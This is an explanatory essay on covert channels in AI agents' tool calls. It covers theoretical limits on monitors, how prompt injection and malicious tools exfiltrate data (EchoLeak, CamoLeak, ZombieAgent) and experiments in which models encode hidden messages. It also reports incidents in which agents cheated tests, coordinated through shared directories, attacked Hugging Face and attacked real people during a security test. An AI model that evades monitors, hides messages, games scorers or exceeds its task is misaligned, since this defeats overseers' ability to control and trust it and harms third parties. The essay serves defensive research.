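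If an agent chooses a priority at random, two runs can differ even though nothing has leaked. A sensible requirement for such agents is probabilistic noninterference, which means that changing the secret should not change the probability of any output. *PACE* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' tool calls, uses this requirement as a standard for comparison but does not claim to meet it. Its defender sees only the proposed calls and their results, and cannot list every context the agent might encounter.

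### A limit on every detector

A defender who accepts some false alarms can look for statistical differences between ordinary calls and calls that carry a message. The cryptographer Christian Cachin showed in 1998 how far this can go. His bound uses relative entropy, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of output *x* from an ordinary agent, and Q(x) is its probability from an agent that is hiding a message. If a monitor raises false alarms at a rate α and misses hidden messages at a rate β, then

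α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β) ≤ D

The bound holds for every monitor because a monitor computes its verdict from the output, and no computation can add evidence missing from the output. For a monitor that never raises a false alarm, the bound simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−D).

The agent from the last section normally marks 5% of printer faults as high priority. If a sender raises this to 10% to get more information through, D is 0.024 bits per ticket. Under the bound, a monitor that may raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary tickets can catch at most about 4% of the sender's tickets. The most it can actually catch is 2%, by flagging one in five high-priority tickets at random.

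Evidence adds up when a monitor considers many calls together. If the tickets are independent, a hundred of them give a D of 2.4 bits, and the bound allows a monitor with no false alarms to miss as few as 19% of such batches. But if D is zero for each call, it is still zero for a hundred. Under the bound, α must then equal 1 − β, so the monitor flags hidden messages exactly as often as ordinary outputs.

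D can be zero even when a message gets through. The AgentMark watermark keeps D at zero by using encrypted bits in place of random numbers, so every action stays as likely as before.

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured how close real monitors come to a limit of this type. The limit depends on total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that clean and leaking systems give to any set of outputs. A monitor that sees only one run cannot have a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on clean and leaking runs) above ½ + ½ TV. For the sender that doubles its use of "high", TV is 0.05, so the best possible balanced accuracy on one ticket is 52.5%.

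In Xu's tests, an assistant serving several customers stated a personal detail that belonged either to the user or to someone else. The mix-ups were accidental, but the bound also applies to deliberate signals. When the two details were equally plausible, the total variation distance was zero, and all nine language models tested as monitors scored about 50%. Lengthening the transcript to 64 turns made no difference. At the other extreme, when the wrong detail was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every case, while the models averaged 60.9%.

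Much of that second failure was avoidable. When Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average score for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may use the available evidence better. When the TV is zero, there is no evidence to use, so even a better model would score 50%.

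### What undetectable messages require

A D of exactly zero is hard to achieve, partly because perfect encryption needs a random key as long as the message. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford require only that no monitor with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish outputs carrying a hidden message from ordinary ones. They prove that this is possible under two conditions, and that both are necessary. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these exist. The second is that the sender can sample from the ordinary distribution of outputs.

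They assume a strong monitor that lacks only the key. It knows the hiding method, the probabilities of ordinary messages and the full history of the conversation, and it may even choose the hidden text. Their definition of a message also covers actions and pauses, so the result extends to tool calls as long as the agent continues to have real choices to make.

We can infer much less from the result about how fast such a channel can be. Hopper and colleagues show that a general-purpose scheme, which works without special knowledge of the probabilities, becomes detectable if it hides more bits than the min-entropy of the outputs. Min-entropy is how surprising the most likely output is, measured in bits. If printer faults are marked medium priority 95% of the time, the min-entropy is 0.07 bits, so a 128-bit key would take at least 1,700 tickets. A sender that knows the exact probabilities can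 hide up to the 0.29 bits per ticket calculated earlier, which reduces the total to about 450.

Hopper and colleagues also warn that their proofs hold only if the sampling is perfect. A person trying to produce independent, typical messages would probably fail, and a real monitor could exploit the errors. An attacker who controls the software around an agent can meet this condition more easily, because that software can sample from the language model repeatedly in the same context. A model acting alone would have to reproduce its usual behavior while sending a message, and whether models can do this needs to be tested.

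The assumption about known probabilities is the hardest to carry over to AI agents. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is circular for a model's written reasoning. A defender can't collect a sample of innocent reasoning without already knowing which reasoning is innocent. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may not suit another.

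This deprives the monitor of the baseline that Cachin's and Hopper's monitors have. It can also work against the sender, because a sender with a wrong idea of what is normal will produce the wrong mix of outputs, and a defender with better records may notice.

### What the receiver knows and the monitor does not

A shared key can hide the message even from a monitor that knows the secret. Suppose ordinary agents mark keyboard faults as medium and high equally often, and a key determines at random, for each ticket, whether "high" means yes or no. The receiver can use the key to read every answer. A monitor that has all the tickets and knows whether the sale is going ahead, but lacks the key, finds no connection between the two, because "high" comes up half the time either way. To expose the connection, a defender would have to rerun the agent with different emails and the same key.

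A receiver can also have more history than the monitor. Someone who can read the ticket queue could interpret a due date matching the previous ticket's as "no" and a due date one day later as "yes". Both dates may be reasonable, and a monitor that receives only the current call cannot determine which answer was sent. Some monitors, such as Claude Code's classifier, are designed to receive only part of this history.

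Tailor proves that if each turn leaks no more than a certain number of bits given what came before, the whole conversation leaks no more than the sum of those limits. A defender can therefore add up the limits for single calls, but the total can be large. Three bits per ticket may be tolerable, but a hundred tickets can carry 300 bits, enough for two 128-bit keys, without any ticket exceeding the limit. Metere's monitor therefore keeps a running total of how much each destination could have received.

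The monitor has some advantages, since it may see the raw text of calls that an outside receiver never sees, and it may have the emails that the agent read. If an attacker put the key in a planted instruction, a defender who finds the instruction also has the key. Anwar and colleagues base a measurement, the steganographic gap, on the difference between what a receiver with the code can do with a message and what a similar reader without it can do with the same message.

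### Ten bad calls in a million

Even an accurate monitor may be of little use if bad calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes a million calls, ten of which carry a hidden message, and a monitor catches 99% of bad calls but also flags 1% of good ones. It will flag about ten bad calls and 10,000 good ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them would take more than 330 hours.

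| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

For half its alerts to be correct, the monitor could flag only one harmless call in 100,000. Claude Code's classifier, which looks for much more conspicuous harm, wrongly blocked 0.4% of real calls. At that rate, a million calls would produce 4,000 false alarms.

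The 99% in this example is also optimistic. If the calls with hidden messages have the same probabilities as ordinary ones, the monitor flags both at a 1% rate. It would have only about a one in ten chance of catching any of the ten bad calls, and would still raise the 10,000 false alarms.

A second check on the flagged calls can help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, it would cut the 10,000 false alerts to 100 and keep nearly all the real ones. But two monitors reading the same call are unlikely to make independent errors, because both tend to flag legitimate but unusual requests.

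Grouping calls can help more. Suppose the million calls come from 100,000 sessions of ten calls each, and all ten bad calls are in one session. If the monitor alerts only when it flags at least five calls in a session, it will almost certainly catch the bad one. The chance of an alert on at least one session with no bad calls is about 0.2%, again assuming independent errors. But a sender that spreads the same ten calls over ten sessions would avoid an alert.

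Comparing runs can also produce false alarms. In one of Xu's tests, monitors told to flag any difference between two runs flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

### The case for checking arguments

Argument checks are still worthwhile. The impossibility results concern a sender that can choose its outputs freely and hide the choice well, and many leaks are much cruder. An attacker who can get an agent to paste a token into a web address has little reason to encode it in ticket priorities, and checks on destinations and known secrets defend directly against the cruder method. All nine of Pandey and colleagues' judges caught the open leak every time.

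Structured fields are also easier to monitor statistically than prose. Anwar and colleagues' objection about the missing baseline is strong for pages of free-form reasoning, but a priority field has two likely values, and a thousand past tickets are enough to estimate their frequencies fairly well. If 5% of printer faults are normally high priority, a batch of 20 will contain five or more high-priority faults by chance only 0.3% of the time. A careless sender that uses both values equally often would produce that result in 99% of batches. A sender that only doubles the rate to 10% is harder to spot, and detecting it would take roughly 600 tickets if false alarms and misses are each limited to 1%.

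Those figures assume that the tickets are comparable. A bad batch of toner could produce a run of urgent faults with no hidden message in any of them, so the defender needs to compare tickets from similar circumstances. The historical tickets must also be free of hidden messages. Tickets written by human staff before the company had an agent would meet that condition, but the agent may normally write tickets differently from the staff it replaced.

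Software can also force structured fields into a fixed form, which is much harder to do with prose. In one set of Tailor's experiments, the decoder's advantage over blind guessing was 0.315 when messages were unrestricted. Rejecting messages that did not fit a schema reduced this advantage to zero, and agents completed 83.3% of their tasks exactly, up from 62.5%. Auditing messages without rejecting any left the advantage at 0.315. Sanitizing the messages reduced it to 0.181, and paraphrasing them reduced it to 0.241.

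The zero is encouraging, but it applies only to the decoders and small open models that Tailor used, and a different decoder might recover something. Still, the comparison is a good reason to prefer checks that block calls over checks that only log them.

Blocking also makes large leaks much slower. With an open notes field, an agent can send a 128-bit key in one ticket. If it can vary only the due date and priority from the earlier audit, the same key takes at least 43 tickets, or about 80 if the agent keeps the values in both fields at their usual frequencies. The delay gives a defender time to notice a planted instruction or change the key. Blocking doesn't protect a yes-or-no secret in the same way, because the answer can still fit in one ticket.

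When a call passes inspection, the defender can therefore state a definite limit on how much information it could carry. For the ticket tool with its form fixed, the contents of one call can carry at most three bits to someone who reads the finished ticket. The inspection cannot show that the agent sent zero bits, or that the priority had nothing to do with the sale.

The exception is a field with only one right answer. Pandey and colleagues prove that if the information an agent may legitimately use fully determines what it discloses, a monitor can check the policy one run at a time. Suppose a company rule made every second report in a week high priority. A monitor with access to the list of reports could then confirm that Agent A's ticket was correct, and it would catch Agent B the first time it wrote "medium".

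## Channels planted by attackers

An attacker outside a company can't write its agent's tool calls. To get a secret out, the attacker has to influence something that shapes those calls, which can be the text the agent reads, a tool it uses, or the model itself.

| Point of entry | What the attacker controls | Where the secret comes from | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | A web page, email, document or code comment | The conversation, or files and messages the agent can open | Whoever runs the server or account the data goes to |
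| A malicious tool | The tool's description, schema, replies and code | Arguments the agent passes to it, sometimes including data from other tools | The tool's operator |
| A tampered model | The training that produced the model's weights | Anything the agent can reach, such as stored user data | A server posing as an ordinary source of information |

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) showed that an agent trained with a hidden trigger can send out stored user data in calls that look like ordinary searches.

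### Planted text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that appears in a web page.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent whose user asked only for a summary of a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched the page, including its title and description, which the user might never see. The researchers planted instructions in different parts of the page, put made-up private data in the agent's context, and recorded every request that reached the attacker's server.

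The agent sent a request to that server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%, which the paper gives as a probability of about 0.89). It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95.0% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply looked normal, so a safety evaluation based only on the reply would have missed those attacks.

This 95.0% is a reason to monitor an agent's calls, though it is easy to misread as evidence that monitoring fails. The evaluations covered the agent's text but not its calls. The private data was in the web address that the agent requested, where a monitor of the calls could have looked for it.

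Lan and colleagues also tested defences, with 30 runs for each. Telling the agent never to follow instructions from web pages lowered the rate of unwanted requests from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the page as untrusted had no effect. With a list of permitted domains, the agent still tried to contact the attacker in every run, but the list blocked every attempt.

The set-up favoured the attacker because the model was small (7 billion parameters), its instructions contained little beyond the format for tool calls, and the private data was already in its context. The test of the permitted-domain list was easy for the defender, because the attacker's domain was plainly not on it.

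Two other results are hard to interpret. Filters that checked the address for suspicious content seemed to reduce the number of attempts, in one case to zero, although they ran outside the model and the paper describes no way for the model to know about them. The researchers also had the agent split the data over several requests. They report that some of the data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of runs, but in the first three requests in only 15.8%. By their own definition, the second figure cannot be lower than the first. It is clearer that splitting made the attack less reliable, since the share of runs with any unwanted request fell from 99% to 77%.

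### What the user can see

Agents sometimes mention an attacker's task in their final reply, which gives the user a chance to react. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, travel, chat and office tools. Some of the attacker's tasks were leaks, and others were different unwanted actions, such as changing a password. GPT-4o read each final reply and judged whether it revealed the attack.

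The table gives results for an attack that the researchers designed not to appear in the agent's reply. Task Shield is a defence that checks whether each proposed call serves the user's request.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Share of successes hidden from the user | Succeeded despite Task Shield | Share of those hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 65% | 11.2% | 96% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 73% | 5.2% | 80% |
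| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 47% | 4.0% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 80% | 20.2% | 89% |

Task Shield stopped most of the attacks on all four models, but those that succeeded were more likely to be hidden. The last column is based on fairly small numbers of successful attacks, from 38 on GPT-4o-mini to 192 on Gemini.

An attack's success rate does not predict how visible it will be. On LLaMA, an older attack succeeded in 32.1% of attempts, almost as often as the new one, but only 2.6% of its attempts both succeeded and stayed hidden, compared with 23.8% for the new attack. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applied the same measures to three models and found that up to 33.7% of attempts on Qwen3-235B succeeded without leaving a trace in the reply.

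This can happen without the agent being deceptive. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks by older methods and found that the final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. The agent had gone back to the user's task before replying in about 68% of the hidden cases, and had stopped after the attacker's task in about 71% of the visible ones.

A visible attack and a hidden one can use exactly the same tool calls, so a monitor that reads the calls has the same evidence in both cases. The difference matters only to someone who relies on the agent's reply. The study covers only single requests, so a user might still notice a hidden attack later in a longer conversation.

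### Checks that depend on wording

A defence that inspects the calls can still check for the wrong thing. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a made-up token, told it to keep the token private, and had it summarise a web page. An attack counted as a success only if the agent leaked the token after reading a page containing the attack and kept it private after reading a clean one.

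GPT-4o leaked the token in none of 200 trials with ten plainly worded types of attack. When the page presented the leak as a routine part of the task, GPT-4o leaked it in 40% of 160 trials. Rewording also raised the rate sharply on four of the five other models. Five paraphrases of one attack had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, so a low average on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can try several versions.

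Rahman and Kim then tested filters on the outgoing call, using pages that asked for the token in its original form or in one of five altered forms. Without a filter, GPT-4o leaked the token in 56.7% of trials. A filter that searched for the exact token lowered this only to 50.0%. An improved filter, which reversed the five known alterations before searching for the token, stopped every leak. But for three new alterations, the leak rate was 33.3% with or without the improved filter.

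A list of permitted destinations stopped everything because the only destination on it was trusted. This works only if the agent doesn't need to contact any others. If it does, a defender would have to track the token through the system in whatever form it takes, which is the aim of information-flow control.

All these tests used an agent that takes a single step. The filters might do worse against an agent that can try again after a refusal or spread the token over several calls.

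A separate model was much better at spotting the attack than the agent was. GPT-4o-mini, asked only whether a page contained instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged all 80 planted pages and no clean ones. Its prompt closely described this type of attack, so Rahman and Kim treat the 100% detection rate as an upper bound.

Results for a bare model may also overstate the risk in a finished product. Rahman and Kim tried some of the same attacks on ChatGPT and got no leaks in 48 trials, although the model they had tested directly leaked in up to 100% of trials. They could not determine what caused the difference. With so few trials, ChatGPT's true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

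### Malicious tools

An agent reads a tool's description, so whoever writes the tool can plant instructions there. The same tool can then receive the stolen data in the arguments of a normal-looking call.

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who runs a tool server that the user has enabled alongside legitimate ones. The attacker cannot see the user's request or the other servers' replies, but plants a description that instructs the agent to finish its normal work and then make one extra call to a logging tool. That call passes on the request, the name of the last server used, that server's reply and the agent's answer.

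The researchers tested four models with five legitimate services, including GitHub and PayPal. In the 18 combinations where the tools worked properly, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs. When it did, the logged data was 77% to 96% accurate. As with AgentMark's hidden bits, the agent could usually still do its job. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the attack changed the agent's task completion rate by less than seven percentage points.

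The extra call is obvious to anyone who reads the log, because the user never asked for it. Spotting the planted description before the call is harder. One detector that Hu and colleagues tried flagged 86% of harmless descriptions.

Newer models vary widely in how well they resist these attacks. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models against 45 attack scenarios in 12 frameworks, the software that connects models to tools. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The choice of framework made little difference. In nine of the frameworks, between 23% and 26% of attacks succeeded, and none of the 12 had a deliberate defence against malicious tool descriptions.

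The researchers counted several outcomes as success. In 64.9% of the successful attacks, the evidence was that the agent had called the attacker's tool. In another 23.0%, they confirmed contact with the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1%, they verified that a secret had arrived. They therefore verified theft in just under 3% of all tests.

Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the planted text as a prompt injection but made the tool call anyway. A monitor that read only the model's prose might have concluded that the attack had failed.

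An attacker can also request private data openly, through a tool's parameters. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes an attack in which a malicious tool declares an argument it does not need, and the agent fills it in with private information. Suppose an attacker supplied the ticket tool and gave it a required field called "recent correspondence". A call that put private messages in that field would pass a check against the schema, because the attacker wrote the schema.

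A tool can steal data even when the agent makes no mistake. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious tool server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through a commercial service. It was an unofficial copy of the service's own software and worked properly for fifteen versions. The next version added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer.

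In that case, the agent's tool call named the right recipient and contained the right text, and the tool added the extra recipient afterwards. Even a perfect monitor of tool calls would have approved the call, so a defender would have had to inspect the tool's code or the email that left the company to find the extra recipient.

Koi noticed the change in the code, but its figures for the damage are guesses. It assumed about 300 organisations were using the package, which would have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

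### Leaks through approved destinations

Lists of permitted destinations worked well in the laboratory, but real companies have to permit services that outsiders can also use. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how data can leave through such a service. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw.

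The attacker sent an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Its reply then included an image address containing internal data, and the employee's browser loaded the image automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites, and it passed the request on to the attacker's server.

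The browser's check approved the first destination but had no control over the second. The channel used a formatted link in a reply instead of a tool call, but it worked in much the same way, because the model wrote a structured output and other software acted on it.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

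### Open leaks and covert ones

Most of these attacks were open leaks that put the data in a web address, a logging tool's arguments or a hidden copy of an email. The attackers didn't need steganography because nobody was checking those places.

*CamoLeak* describes a flaw that a Legit Security researcher found in June 2025 in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. An attacker could hide instructions in a proposed code change. When a developer asked the assistant about the change, it worked with that developer's permissions, so it could read private code that the attacker couldn't.

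The data left through GitHub's own image service, which fetches pictures from other sites. The service accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed, so the assistant could not write stolen data into a new address. Instead, it chose from a set of addresses that GitHub had already signed for the attacker. The attacker, whose server supplied the images, could work out the data from which images the browser requested and in what order. GitHub fixed the flaw in August 2025 by turning off images in the assistant's replies.

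Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports a similar flaw in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, so it could open them only as given. The researchers supplied a list of fixed addresses, and ChatGPT's choice of which ones to open conveyed the data. They reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in December.

Both are covert channels in the sense used since Lampson. The system would accept every address, and no single request contains the secret, so a filter that searches each request for private data would find none. Each free choice among 32 addresses carries five bits, so sending a 128-bit key would take 26 requests.

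Neither channel is well hidden, though. Dozens of consecutive requests for nearly identical addresses on one site would look strange in a log, and a monitor that checked the whole session could flag them.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter rule for ChatGPT. The system now checks whether an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen the exact address. If not, ChatGPT has to look elsewhere or warn the user before opening it. OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted sites because many trusted sites redirect visitors to other sites, and because a list would produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

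The rule targets private data inside an address. OpenAI describes it as one of several layers of defence, and does not claim it limits what a choice between two public addresses could reveal.

CamoLeak and ZombieAgent are the best evidence here of leaks outside the laboratory that are at least partly hidden. Security researchers demonstrated both on live products, and neither account describes a real victim. The one malicious tool found in real use copied emails in plain text. There seems to be no public report of an attacker hiding data in an ordinary field such as a ticket's priority or due date.

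That may be partly because attackers have had little need to. ZombieAgent suggests that they turn to subtler methods when simple ones are blocked, since its designers had ChatGPT choose between addresses only after OpenAI had stopped it from changing them. A well-hidden channel would also be less likely to be noticed. But an attacker has to get instructions to the agent somehow, and an investigator who searched the agent's emails, web pages and tool descriptions would be more likely to find those instructions than to notice anything wrong with the tickets.

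## Channels produced by the model itself

If a model sets up a covert channel of its own accord, an investigator has no planted instruction to find. The model also has no attacker to supply a code, arrange for someone to read the message or give it a reason to send one. Four conditions must therefore hold together:

- The model can encode, which means writing an output that carries the message and still does its job.
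- A receiver can decode the output.
- The two share a reading, so that both apply the same rule to the same details.
- The model has a reason to send the message.

The receiver could be a later copy of the same model, another agent, or someone outside the company. A later copy shares the sender's tendencies, which should help it interpret the message as intended, but it has no record of the earlier run unless the sender left one where the copy will look. Another agent may run on a different model, and models differ greatly in how well they decode hidden messages. An outsider has no obvious way to agree on a code with a model that nobody has instructed to use one. If the outsider plants the code in a web page, that is ordinary prompt injection.

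Most of the research concerns encoding and decoding, and nearly all of it uses prose.

### Teaching a model to hide its reasoning

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes an early experiment that tested whether a model could hide a step of its reasoning in innocent wording and use that step a few words later. The same model was both sender and receiver within a single answer.

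Researchers trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views. Each user's biography gave a year of birth and said that the user liked or disliked the president elected when the user was a certain age. The model had to work out the election year to infer whether the user was liberal or conservative. It could make this inference when it wrote out the steps, but not when it answered directly.

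The researchers then trained another version on 2,000 examples in which each of the 18 possible election years had its own bland opening sentence. A choice among 18 sentences carries about 4.2 bits. This version matched users' politics more often than the one that answered directly, although a reader would see no reasoning about the user. A version that began with a random opening sentence did no better than a direct answer, so the gain came from the code rather than the extra words.

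The model failed to learn to use the code accurately in two of six training runs, even though the researchers had designed the code and demonstrated it 2,000 times. Roger and Greenblatt thought models of the time were unlikely to hide reasoning like this on their own, because in earlier tests, rewording a model's reasoning had not hurt its answers to maths and logic problems.

Motwani and colleagues (2024) studied messages between agents in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. They scored separate skills, such as using ciphers and coordinating, and whether the group managed to communicate. Such studies commonly report an end-to-end success rate, which is how often the receiver gets the right message.

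### Scoring the sender and the receiver separately

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined what that figure leaves out. They gave a model an ordinary request, a short private message and one of six encoding rules, and asked it to write a reply that would answer the request and carry the message. The same model then received the reply, the request and the rule, and tried to recover the message. Three models each wrote 400 replies under each rule, 7,200 in all.

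A fixed program that was given the private message also searched every reply for it, using a list of possible patterns, so it could find messages that the receiving model had missed.

| Model | Receiver recovered the message | Program found it, original checks | Program found it, expanded checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.9% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | about 46.5% | 47.5% |
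| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.2% | 42.8% | 71.0% |

The last column exists because of an odd result from Gemini. Under a rule that called for binary code, the program found no visible binary digits in Gemini's 400 replies, yet Gemini itself recovered the message from 331 of them. The researchers looked at the replies and found that many carried the code in the lengths or first letters of words, which the rules had not specified.

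The researchers added six checks for such patterns and found messages in 706 replies, 675 of them from Gemini. These matches are unlikely to be coincidental, because the same checks found nothing in 1,500 replies that the researchers had paired with unrelated messages. However, they devised some of the checks after seeing the replies, and they treat these results as exploratory.

With the original checks, the model that passed messages best looked like the worst at encoding them. A defender who searches only for familiar codes could misjudge a model in the same way.

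### How one success rate misleads

A reply can contain the message even when the receiver fails to read it. The program found the message in 168 of the 2,379 replies on which the receivers failed, or 7%. This is a minimum, because the program checks for a limited number of patterns. A message that today's receiver cannot read also stays in the log, where a better receiver might read it later.

Given the same 158 replies, each carrying a message in its word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. Gemini had written 153 of the replies, so it may have had an advantage in reading its own style. But a test that used only Claude Haiku as the receiver would have missed almost all of the messages.

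To find out where the weaker receivers went wrong, Tailor and colleagues explained to them how to extract the hidden symbols from 72 of Gemini's replies. Claude's score rose from 5 to 57, and GPT's from 16 to 30. When given the correct symbols, GPT reconstructed all 72 messages and Claude 56. Much of Claude's original failure therefore came from not knowing where to look, because it had the general rule but not the form in which Gemini had applied it.

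A high success rate can also mislead, because a model may recover a message it did not encode correctly. One rule required the first letters of successive sentences to spell the message. Claude placed every letter correctly in 221 of 400 replies but recovered the message from 316, including 108 in which it had not placed every letter correctly.

An editing test suggests one reason, which is that Gemini may correct misprints that aren't words. The researchers changed a single character of the hidden message in 58 replies and checked that the new version was there. Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the changed one in only four. It returned the original when "media molds us" became "meeia molds us", but the changed version when "virtual care here" became "virtual case here". When the researchers replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

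A receiver can use its knowledge of English spelling to repair small errors in an English phrase, but it can't repair an encryption key this way. Success rates measured on short phrases therefore probably overstate how reliably the same models could pass a key.

In 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries, the program found neither a known pattern nor the message in plain view. Some of those replies may use an unidentified pattern, and in others the receiver may have completed the phrase from fragments.

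Success rates also do not measure concealment. Some replies contained an undisguised Base64 string that a human reader would notice at once, but the receiver's correct answer still counted as a success.

The same problem affects tests of defences. If the receiver recovers less after a defender starts altering messages, the hidden information may be gone, or it may still be there but harder for the receiver to read. Tailor and colleagues recommend measuring both what the text contains and what the receiver recovers, before and after the change.

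### Arriving at the same code

Those researchers gave the sender and receiver the same rule, but two agents in a real system would have to find one themselves. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier agents developed a private shared meaning for ordinary messages through repeated interaction. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that the main obstacle for agents that had not planned together was agreeing on exact details.

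Details are such an obstacle because the chances of a mismatch add up. Suppose a code depends on five separate choices, and two agents would independently make the same choice 80% of the time on each. They would agree on all five only about a third of the time, and one mismatch may be enough to garble the message.

A very obvious signal avoids most of this. Two copies of a model might both take a high-priority ticket to mean "yes" without discussing it. But a defender can also guess an obvious code, and can ask another copy of the same model how it would interpret the ticket. Two agents that interact repeatedly can hide their signals better, because their interpretation then depends on a history that a fresh copy has not seen.

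### Instructions, rewards and the model's own aims

A model might send a hidden message because someone told it to, because doing so raises a score, or because the message serves the model's own aims, and only the last would count as scheming.

Tailor and colleagues' models were following instructions. Gemini sometimes chose the form of the code, but it did not decide to send a secret message. Roger and Greenblatt's model had learned from demonstrations, which is also no evidence that it wanted to hide anything. Dineen and colleagues' agents were told to keep the secret, but their behaviour was driven by a shared score that rose when the receiver got it right.

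A model could also learn to hide messages because of how training rewards it. Roger and Greenblatt point out that training usually rewards correct answers and may penalise some of the reasoning behind them, perhaps because it is long or not what users expect. A model that could use this reasoning without writing it openly would earn more reward for correct answers and incur fewer penalties. It would first have to find a workable code by chance, though, and ordinary text contains very few examples of one.

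It is hardest to show that a model chose its aim itself, because its stated reasons may be unreliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task.

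In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Although the investigation did not concern secret communication, it shows that a monitor cannot take a model's written reasons at face value, which makes scheming harder both to confirm and to rule out.

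Anthropic says it does not currently see such behaviour in practice. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK institute (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### An unapproved message board

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most important real case, in which agents in the company's own research systems were supposed to work separately but left each other messages in places such as directory names and web addresses. OpenAI attributes this to cheating on tests and to habits carried over from training in teams.

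Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test in which each agent had to break into a program using one specified flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they shared a software store with other agents. One of them put a request for help in the name of a new directory. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

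The messages were mostly abbreviated English, so the agents did not need a secret code to understand each other. When they did need a new convention, it could take hours to catch on, even though they could discuss it openly. One agent created a directory as its mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever left a message there. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea and set up its own. Within minutes it tried to write to another agent's mailbox, but that agent didn't have one, and the idea spread only later.

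Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity. At least 19 posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures showed who wrote each message but left its text readable, so the agents were using cryptography to establish trust rather than to conceal anything.

Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The tools tagged 97 as interested in how the test was scored, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. About 60% appeared to be motivated mainly by finding out how the scorer worked. The agents believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions and fail them for cheating. Because it did not check for this, many agents already had an answer that would have passed, yet they went on cheating long afterwards.

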